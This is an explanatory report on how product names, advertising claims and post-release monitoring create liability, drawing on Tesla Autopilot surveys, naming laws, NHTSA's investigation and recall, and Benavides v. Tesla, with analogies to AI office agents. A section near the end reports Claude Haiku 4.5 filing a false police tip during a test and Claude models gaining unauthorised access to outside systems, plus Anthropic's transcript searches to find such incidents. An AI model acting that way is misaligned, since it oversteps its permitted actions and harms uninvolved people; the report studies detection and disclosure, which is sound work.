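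In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. The researchers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, drawn at random from five, without mentioning the carmaker or describing what the systems did. They then asked which activities would be safe while each system was on.

| Question | Autopilot | The other four names |
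|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to take your hands off the wheel? | 48% said yes | 33% or fewer said yes |
| Is it safe to take a nap? | 6% said yes | About 3% said yes |

The other names were Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Because the drivers knew only the name, the survey is good evidence of what the word "Autopilot" suggests. Tesla objected that the sample did not represent its owners, who know much more about the system. That criticism is fair if the question is how owners behave, but it matters less for advertising, which is aimed at people who don't own the product yet.

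In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American motoring club AAA, described the same driving system to 90 people using one of two invented names. Some learned about "AutonoDrive" in a briefing that stressed what it could do. The rest learned about "DriveAssist" in a briefing that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibilities. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group. People in the AutonoDrive group were also more likely to overestimate what the system could do and to think a driver would be comfortable holding a phone while using it.

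The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing, because the researchers changed both together. This may not matter much to a lawyer, since a company that picks a bold name will usually write bold advertisements too. The study is less useful to a developer that wants to know whether renaming its product would be enough.

Neither study measured crashes or observed how anyone behaved on an ordinary drive. A person who tells a researcher that napping is safe might never try it. Comparing the crash rates of cars whose systems have different names wouldn't show whether the names affect crashes either, because the cars, software, drivers and roads also differ.

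A 2022 survey by the Institute suggests that experience can outweigh a name. It covered about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. In 2019, people unfamiliar with the systems had thought "Super Cruise" sounded less capable than "Autopilot". But Cadillac's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, and people who do that every day may come to trust the car whatever the system is called. Users would probably come to trust an AI agent with a modest name in the same way if it went months without an obvious mistake.

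### Naming rules in California, Britain, Germany and China

While the Tesla case was pending, California passed a law specifically about product names. Other countries have addressed such names through criminal offences, competition law and ministry instructions.

| Place | Rule | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California | Vehicle Code 24011.5 forbids naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. Sellers must also describe the feature's functions and limits to the buyer. | In force since January 2023 |
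| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain terms for vehicles authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence for a business to confuse users about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. | The government consulted on the reserved terms in 2025 and aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 |
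| Germany | General law on misleading advertising | A Munich court ruled against Tesla in 2020, and Tesla appealed |
| China | The industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. | Instruction given in April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car |

The German case began when a business-funded association that polices unfair advertising complained about the phrases "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving". The Drive describes the result as a ban on advertising the capabilities of Tesla's driver-assistance system. The ruling came from a first-instance court, so it is weak evidence of what Germany's higher courts would accept.

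A list of forbidden words is quick to enforce, because an official only has to read the advertisement. But companies can invent new words faster than a ministry can ban them, and a list containing "self-driving" would not catch "Autopilot". California's test covers any name that gives the wrong impression, but applying it means arguing over what reasonable people think. Britain will use both methods. Its list is better grounded than the others because the Act also sets up a process for deciding which vehicles can drive themselves, and a company whose car passes may use the reserved terms.

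European regulators got Tesla to change its branding in 2026 without winning a lawsuit over the name. Tesla wanted approval to sell its more advanced system across Europe. Dutch regulators had accepted a restricted version in April but stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". In October Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l'arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026) says that Germany obtained the change and promised in return to support quick approval at European level. The new name also applies in Britain, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site.

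A regulator that controls access to a market can therefore get a name changed much faster than one that has to prove deception. The FDA controls access to the market for medical devices. No regulator does this for most AI agents, because a developer can sell an office agent without anyone's approval.

### Why the buyers could not sue together

Tesla's customers have also tried to get their money back, which has proved much harder than getting a name changed. They brought a class action in federal court in California. If a judge certifies a class, a few people can sue on behalf of thousands, which makes it worthwhile to fight over sums too small for individual lawsuits. The customers disputed a statement on Tesla's website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving.

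To sue as a class over this statement, the buyers had to show that practically all of them had seen it. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin accepted that they had. Because Tesla sells directly to the public rather than through independent dealers, she thought people considering an expensive package were "highly likely to visit the website". *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes her finding that the Autopilot page was typically the only detailed written description Tesla provided. She inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars would have read it.

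On 16 October 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that they held the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The court did not decide whether the hardware statement was false, and the lawsuit continues. The buyers' lawyers said the panel had not fully appreciated how important the statement was to Tesla's marketing. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for certifying such class actions.

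Lin's inference about how people shop seems realistic, and most buyers probably read the web page about hardware, but some may not have. A name avoids much of this difficulty, because people can hardly buy Full Self-Driving without seeing what it is called. If customers of an AI developer sued over the name of its agent, they could probably show common exposure much more easily than these buyers could. They would still have to deal with other things that individual customers had seen, such as warnings, and with any clause in the terms of service that bars class actions.

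The ruling doesn't restrict regulators, who don't have to show which buyers had read which page.

### Names for AI agents

None of the vehicle laws applies to an office agent, so they can guide its developer only by analogy. But the FTC's rule on deception already covers names and slogans such as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer".

"Agent" by itself is probably safe. The software industry uses the word for any program that takes actions. Customers may think of a travel agent or an estate agent, someone competent who acts in their interest, but the word isn't a promise of any particular result. The risk increases when the developer adds a job to the name, as in "claims agent", which suggests expertise in insurance claims.

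"Autonomous" is a harder case. A Tesla with driver assistance isn't autonomous, because a person has to watch the road, but the invented paperwork agent from the knee-operation case can fill in and submit a form with nobody watching. Its developer could truthfully call it autonomous. But customers are likely to think the word also means the agent's work is good enough that they needn't check it. Cox's reasoning about "Autopilot" fits closely, because "autonomous" also has an accurate meaning and a misleading one that helps sales.

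Calling a product an "AI employee" is a broader promise. A business that hires a clerk expects her to ask when she is unsure, remember what her manager told her last week and notice when a form looks odd. A buyer who believes the name may dismiss the person who used to catch mistakes. In its complaint against Air AI, which sold its telephone agent as a replacement for human staff, the FTC treated such promises as factual claims. Any comparison with human staff should include the awkward cases that take up most of a good clerk's attention.

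"Expert-level" has the clearest meaning of the four, but only if the developer specifies the experts and the tasks. An agent could outperform most programmers on a coding test and still be worse at handling procedure codes than a new hospital clerk.

Unlike a car, an agent has no single level of automation. The most important thing for the driver of any Level 2 car to know is that she has to keep watching. An agent might sort receipts almost perfectly and handle pension choices badly, so "autonomous" would be fair for one job and reckless for the other. Copying Tesla's solution and calling the product "Autonomous Agent (Supervised)" wouldn't help much, because a customer who found that receipts didn't need her supervision might stop supervising the pension forms as well. It would be more useful to keep the name neutral and describe each task separately: "Sorts your receipts. Drafts your appeals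 for you to check."

Agents also improve much faster than cars have. Developers can object that a strict rule would force them to give a product a modest name that will be out of date within months. The objection has some merit, and a forecast about an agent may well come true sooner than Tesla's did. Yet a customer who buys in March has to rely on the agent as it is in March, which was Cox's point about the present tense. Software is also easy to rename, so the developer can wait until its tests justify a name that claims more. It should repeat the tests after each major update, in case the new model is worse at a job that customers no longer supervise because of the name.

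Testing a name before using it would cost developers very little. They could show people only the name, as in the Institute's survey, and ask which jobs they would hand over without checking the result. A better experiment would give two groups the same agent, with the same instructions but under different names, and count how many people in each group open a form before approving it. In the earlier example, customers left 40% of their forms unopened, and 40 customers lost money every month. If calling the agent "Paperwork Autopilot" raised the unopened share to 50%, ten more customers would lose money every month.

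## Watching use after release and correcting the product or the claim

After release, a developer can observe how people use its agent, which it could only estimate before. If the invented paperwork agent's logs show that customers approve 40% of their forms without opening them, or that thousands of customers now use it to choose pension options, the developer can no longer say that either behaviour was unexpected. In several fields, makers are legally expected to act on what they learn this way.

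### The duty to warn after a sale

General Motors learned soon after releasing its 1953 Buicks that the power brakes on some of them could fail. It told dealers to repair any that came in for service but didn't tell the owners. One owner whose brakes had failed took his car to a garage, where an employee forgot about the brakes, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a maker that discovers a life-threatening defect shortly after the sale must promptly warn people about it.

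Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement turns this into a general rule. A seller must give a warning after the sale if four conditions hold:

- It knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on what it tells them.
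- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Not every state accepts this duty. A duty to recall the product is even rarer. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall only if the government requires a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

The conditions about finding and reaching people protect a company like the maker of a 20-year-old lawnmower that has changed hands three times. They would rarely protect an agent's developer, because the developer has an account for every customer and can show each one a message before the next form goes out. But section 10 would not help the knee customer, whose loss was purely financial.

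Advertising law covers her kind of loss and already binds developers. Whenever a company runs an advertisement, it needs a reasonable basis for the claims in it. If insurers start refusing far more of the insurance claims the agent files than the developer's tests predicted, the developer may no longer have a reasonable basis for saying "It files your insurance claims", even if it had good evidence at launch.

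### Incident reports for devices and AI systems

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires device makers to collect and analyse data on their devices "actively and systematically" throughout the devices' lives. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents if it could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The AI Act imposes a similar monitoring duty for high-risk systems.

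| Rules | What the maker must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause one if they happened again | 30 days | 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| EU medical devices | Serious incidents | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
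| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

American device rules count user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so a maker can't leave an incident out of its reports just because the patient pressed the wrong button. If the maker corrects the device to reduce a health risk, including by changing its label, it generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days.

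The AI Act's duties in the table will have no practical effect until its high-risk rules start. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A wrong procedure code that costs somebody money would not normally be serious enough for either rule.

### What investigators found about Autopilot

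American carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, when they determine that their cars have a safety defect. In August 2021 the agency began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault.

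The other 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car ran off the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the evidence on driver attention. Investigators could measure how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Investigators could see what the driver did in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

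These drivers had passed Tesla's attention check, which at the time relied largely on detecting a hand on the steering wheel. But a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. A developer would make Tesla's mistake if it recorded only that the paperwork agent's customer clicked "approve", because the customer can click without reading the form.

Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Its steering feature, Autosteer, switched off if a driver adjusted the steering, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency criticised the name "Autopilot", saying it suggested that drivers were not in control. It concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Such misuse apparently played a role in at least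 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA did not find that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, and it lacked the data to do so. For the most part, Tesla's cars automatically report only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. Investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data system had missed. So the agency looked at how the crashes happened and whether drivers could have avoided them. That seems enough to justify a better attention check, which would leave most of Autopilot's benefits intact, but it wouldn't justify a ban.

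### The recall and the inquiry into it

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars, which covered every model with any version of Autopilot. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

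Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and made Autosteer easier to switch on and off. It also added checks on using Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, the roads it was designed for. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could eventually lose the use of Autosteer. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended confining the feature to the roads it was designed for, but the update didn't do this.

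When a software update is classed as a recall, the manufacturer must file it publicly, notify owners and report regularly on progress. Earlier in the investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it would file a recall for another Autopilot update and, if not, on what grounds, according to the trade site Teslarati. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that need a garage visit usually reach a much smaller share of cars.

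On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its main investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could then easily reverse. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

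The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year or so before September 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month between the recall and late April. The drop doesn't prove the update worked, because the cars received it at different times and the two counts may not be equally complete. The agency's tests are more troubling because they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began if the camera that watches the driver was covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

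Better monitoring might not be enough. The researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers can have their eyes on the road while their minds are "a million miles away". If she is right, no alert will keep drivers attentive, and regulators may have to restrict where people can use such a system.

NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry, more than two and a half years after opening it. A separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust moved to a more serious stage in March 2026, Newsday reports, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows it was still active in August. The agency doesn't always find a defect. In July it ended a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because it had seen little evidence of a hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over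 unexpected braking* (2026).

NHTSA gives other companies' software fixes the same scrutiny. In November, it opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Waymo's fix for school-bus violations, which covers 2,895 vehicles, CBT News reports.

### A monitoring procedure for an agent

No American regulator has comparable recall powers over an office agent, so its developer would have to adopt the method voluntarily. It would start by sampling real use. Suppose staff check 10,000 of the paperwork agent's million forms each month against the source letters and records. At the 0.5% error rate from the earlier example, they should find about 50 errors, and the count would rarely reach 70 by chance. If the true rate doubled, they would find about 100.

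A single random sample can miss a serious problem with one kind of form. Suppose benefit appeals make up 2% of the forms, and an update raises the error rate on them from 0.5% to 5%. The sample would contain about 200 appeals, and the errors among them would rise from one to ten. Total errors would rise only from about 50 to 59, which could easily be chance. The developer should therefore take a separate, larger sample of the forms on which mistakes do the most harm. In a sample of 2,000 appeals, the same change would raise the number of errors from 10 to 100.

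These forms contain diagnoses, salaries and bank details, so customers have good reason to object to strangers reading them. Much of the monitoring can be done without anyone reading the forms. The developer can count refusals and record how long customers keep a form open before approving it. To find out what people use the agent for, it can use software to sort the tasks into categories and discard the text. Anthropic described such a tool, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. The minimum protects individuals but can hide a rare, dangerous use. For cases that need a human reader, the developer could ask customers' permission, remove names and delete the copies after review.

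The developer should next compare actual use with the uses it validated. If tasks it never tested become common, it should test them or block them. Developers that sell through other businesses may not see how their agents are used, so their contracts should require deployers to pass on complaints and usage counts.

The developer should also decide in advance what will lead it to correct the product or the claim, because it is easy to find reasons to delay once a feature earns money.

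| What the developer finds | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the monthly sample of 10,000 forms | 70 | Return the worst-affected forms to draft-only until it has fixed the problem |
| Customers choosing pension options, an untested use | 1,000 a month, or one irreversible loss | Block the task until it has tested it |
| A wrong code in a form the agent has already sent | Any case in which the customer can still appeal | Tell her about the error and the deadline |
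| Insurers' refusals | Twice the rate in the tests behind the advertisement | Withdraw "It files your insurance claims" |

The thresholds are invented, and a real developer would set them by the size of the possible loss. The third response matters most to people the error has already affected, because fixing the agent doesn't help a customer whose form has already gone out. The developer should also measure whether each correction changed what customers do, as NHTSA is trying to do with Tesla's.

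### When an update makes an old test or warning untrue

An agent's test result can go out of date within weeks, when the developer releases a new version, whereas a carmaker's crash test remains a fair description of the car it sold.

Warnings can also go out of date. "Check the draft before you send it" is good advice until an update lets the agent send forms itself. The customer may then wait for a draft that never arrives. A warning about a fault that the developer has fixed does less harm, but it distracts customers from the warnings that still matter.

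Device law deals with frequent changes by letting a maker ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future modifications together with the device, an option available since 2022. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. The maker doesn't need a new authorisation for an update that stays within the plan, but may need one for an update that doesn't.

An agent developer could keep a similar plan without anyone's permission. For each advertised use and each warning, it would record the test that supports it and the version tested. Before releasing an update to everyone, it would repeat those tests, try the update on a small share of customers and keep the old version ready in case results got worse. Deployers also need notice of model changes, because a business that tested its claims-processing app on one model can't rely on those results if the developer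 substitutes another.

### How Anthropic detected and disclosed a false police tip

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them, but they found it in the website's records.

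According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Slow detection needs a different remedy from slow reporting, because every deadline in the device rules and the AI Act starts when the maker becomes aware of an incident. A company that takes ten weeks to notice an incident and reports it the next day has met the deadline, so only a duty to monitor addresses slow detection.

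Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for broken instructions could easily have missed the tip. A list of every form the model had sent to an outside website would probably have been more useful, and because this was a test, reviewing that list would not have intruded on any customer's privacy.

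Anthropic had already had difficulty finding more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only while gathering material for the evaluator METR. Having the records was not enough, because the first search had covered too few of them and missed the set that contained this incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as severe.

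On 9 October, Anthropic published its account of the police tip and other cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The account describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic also restricted the activity that had caused the problem by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Bot Mutiny adds that this will last until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

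The duty to warn customers would not have covered the Philadelphia police, who had bought nothing from Anthropic. An agent can affect people who have never heard of its developer, so the developer needs a way to notify them too.

### Does monitoring punish the makers who look?

Monitoring records, like a hazard table, can help an injured customer in court, and a developer that never counted unopened forms has no embarrassing figure to hand over. Anthropic's disclosure drew criticism that a company that ran no such searches would have avoided. Tesla could make a similar complaint. Most of the rivals NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so a simple count of reported crashes would make Tesla look worse partly because it receives more data. NHTSA recognised this and did not rely on such a count.

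Section 10 also covers risks that a seller "reasonably should know" about, but under the Restatement's commentary, sellers have to look for those risks less than the phrase suggests. The commentary describes constant monitoring of products in the field as usually too burdensome to require, so the duty mostly arises when information reaches the seller or the seller has reason to suspect a serious risk. Courts have traditionally required continuous testing and monitoring only for prescription drugs and medical devices.

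That reasoning doesn't apply well to an agent, because the developer often already has the data and can count refusals with little effort. A court could expect the developer to check those counts without treating the agent as a medical device. Requiring the developer to read customers' forms would be much harder to justify, because the burden would include the customers' loss of privacy.

The law also gives some protection to makers that monitor their products and then fix them. In federal court, an injured person generally can't use a safety improvement made after her injury to prove that the product was defective. But she may still be able to use the internal report that led to the improvement, and California's courts allow the improvement itself as evidence in strict liability cases. Under the FDA's rules, an incident report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

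A reporting duty that applies to every company would do more to remove the advantage a company gains by not looking for problems. NHTSA identified more than half of the 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation by reviewing reports it had ordered carmakers to submit. But the public sees only part of such reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the federal records and questioned how much anyone outside the agency can learn from the redacted records. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but it also keeps customers and independent researchers from checking whether a correction worked.

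## How a court weighed claims, warnings and a careless driver: Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered one of the hundreds of Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied. The jury weighed Tesla's design, warnings and advertising against the conduct of a driver who admitted he wasn't watching the road. In August 2025 it found Tesla partly responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and for severe injuries to her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla has appealed.

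Judge Beth Bloom set out much of the legal reasoning before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla had asked her to end the case without a trial. To rule on that request, she had to consider whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, giving them the benefit of any doubt about the facts. Her order is therefore a good guide to which arguments Florida law allows, but it doesn't establish which of them are true.

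### The crash

George McGee regularly commuted about 100 miles between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys and used Autopilot for most of his driving. On 25 April 2019 he was driving home in his Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. The car's cruise control capped its speed at 45 miles an hour because the road wasn't a highway. McGee overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62, but the automatic steering stayed on.

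According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing beside it.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

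McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash, or made it less severe, by paying attention. They disputed whether Tesla had helped cause his carelessness.

### Where drivers could use Autopilot

The plaintiffs' first design theory was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it was designed to work. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road has sharp bends, cross traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, yet the software let McGee use Autosteer there. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have geofenced the feature, using the car's location to disable it on unsuitable roads. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have done this in 2019. The car could already identify the class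 of road it was on and restrict its speed accordingly.

Tesla relied on guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use each feature. Bloom did not think this settled the matter. Tesla already stopped drivers from using Autosteer with a door open, with the seat belt unfastened or above 90 miles an hour, so it had not left safety entirely to their judgment. By analogy, an agent developer that blocks some dangerous tasks would have trouble arguing that customers are always responsible for the tasks they choose.

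### How Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention

The second theory concerned the attention check, which measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Tesla argued that a faster alert about missing hands would have made no difference, because its sensors had detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds. Bloom answered that this was "precisely the problem", since a driver groping for a phone had passed the check. The plaintiffs' expert Missy Cummings argued that monitoring the driver's face would have revealed his inattention sooner.

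The penalty for failing the check was also weak. After three warnings a driver got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but he could restore it by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car and took 2.5 minutes on average to reset the system. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's system had recorded his strikeouts and still let him use Autopilot, which made his inattention easier to foresee.

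Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that a week-long Autopilot suspension would have prevented the crash, because McGee either would not have had Autopilot that day or would have paid more attention to avoid losing it. Tesla called this speculation, and Moore did rely partly on weak evidence, undocumented conversations with other Tesla owners. But Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension, and Bloom thought the company could hardly claim to have done so without considering whether it would improve safety.

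### The NTSB's recommendations and industry practice

Neither theory depended on hindsight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't order a company to change its products. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. The NTSB called steering-wheel force a "poor surrogate" for engagement. Tesla did not respond.

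Tesla says that NHTSA rejected the recommendations. But the letter Tesla cites dates from June 2020, more than a year after the crash, so it can't be the reason Tesla didn't change the design before then.

Tesla also argued that the car met every industry standard of its time and that no standards body had called for geofencing. Under Florida law, compliance with industry standards is evidence that a design is sound, but it isn't conclusive. Otherwise an industry could protect itself by agreeing to do very little. The plaintiffs could point to General Motors, whose Super Cruise system already worked only on suitable highways. Tesla replied that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needs stricter limits. That distinction is fair, and it explains why General Motors needed a geofence more than Tesla did, but it doesn't show that Tesla could do without one. Bloom left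 the comparison to the jury.

Tesla had a better answer to a third theory, that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm once it detected the obstacles. The company said it had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no 2019 car would have stopped for the side of a parked SUV at night. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to show this. Bloom admitted the night-time tests into evidence but excluded daylight tests in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles an hour.

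The braking theory survived anyway because Florida still uses the consumer expectations test, which doesn't require proof of a safer design. The plaintiffs could argue that an ordinary buyer would expect a car that had detected an obstacle to respond to it.

Bloom rejected some of the plaintiffs' expert evidence, including Moore's opinion that Tesla had created a serious risk by selling "beta" software. Moore never explained what Tesla meant by the word or why beta software was more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a "beta" or "preview" label on an AI agent would prove little without evidence of what the developer had left untested.

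### Why the warning claim survived an unread manual

Tesla's first argument on warnings was that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she was not convinced that this was obvious to ordinary buyers, given the product's name and what Tesla had said about it.

Bloom then considered the messages on the car's screen, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Florida courts expect a warning to mention the possible consequences of ignoring it, such as serious injury or death. The screen messages didn't, so she classed them as instructions rather than warnings.

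The manual was much better. It repeatedly warned that drivers must not depend on Autopilot to avoid a collision and that doing so could kill them. Bloom said these warnings appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but she did not rule on whether they were adequate.

McGee had never read the warnings. In Florida that usually defeats a claim, because better wording can't help someone who doesn't read it, but there is an exception when the maker is to blame for the failure to read. Tesla supplied the manual through the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings were hard to reach there. A jury could therefore find the warnings defective because of where Tesla put them.

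This was probably the weaker of the two claims that went to trial. McGee knew a manual existed and didn't look for it. He also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the warnings. The plaintiffs used that answer to argue that the warnings were inadequate, but it also suggests that a more accessible manual wouldn't have changed how he drove.

### What McGee and other drivers believed

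McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not detect stop signs, and that reacting to them was his job. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but trusts the first mate to take over safely.

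These beliefs are compatible, and together they describe over-reliance well. A person can accept responsibility for checking an agent's work and still assume the agent will catch anything serious.

Tesla's public statements encouraged that kind of trust. In a 2016 video, Tesla said of the person in the driver's seat, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's radar gave its cars "superhuman sensors". Shortly before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that, by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe.

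There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard any of Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. He said he had probably watched videos online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

The plaintiffs also had a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. If Tesla chose the drivers at random, the true share in the group it sampled from was probably between 5% and 9%. Bloom called this a "significant number" of consumers, but 93% of the drivers didn't make the mistake, and her order doesn't give the question's wording or explain how Tesla chose them. German drivers may also understand the name differently from Americans. On its own, the figure is poor evidence of what an ordinary Florida buyer expected.

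The survey may also have measured the wrong belief. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, so he might well have given the right answer. He mistakenly believed that the car would save him if he looked away, and far more people might share that belief. The survey is more useful as evidence of what Tesla knew. The company had studied whether its product confused drivers and had learned that 7% of them dangerously misunderstood it, which would be 7,000 people out of 100,000 customers.

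### Why the misrepresentation claim failed

The plaintiffs also sued for negligent misrepresentation, but Bloom dismissed that claim. In Florida, a person can win such a case only if she relied on the false statement herself. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, and nothing suggested that they had ever heard Tesla's statements about Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that it was enough for McGee to have relied on the statements and injured the two as a result, but Bloom found that argument clearly contrary to Florida law.

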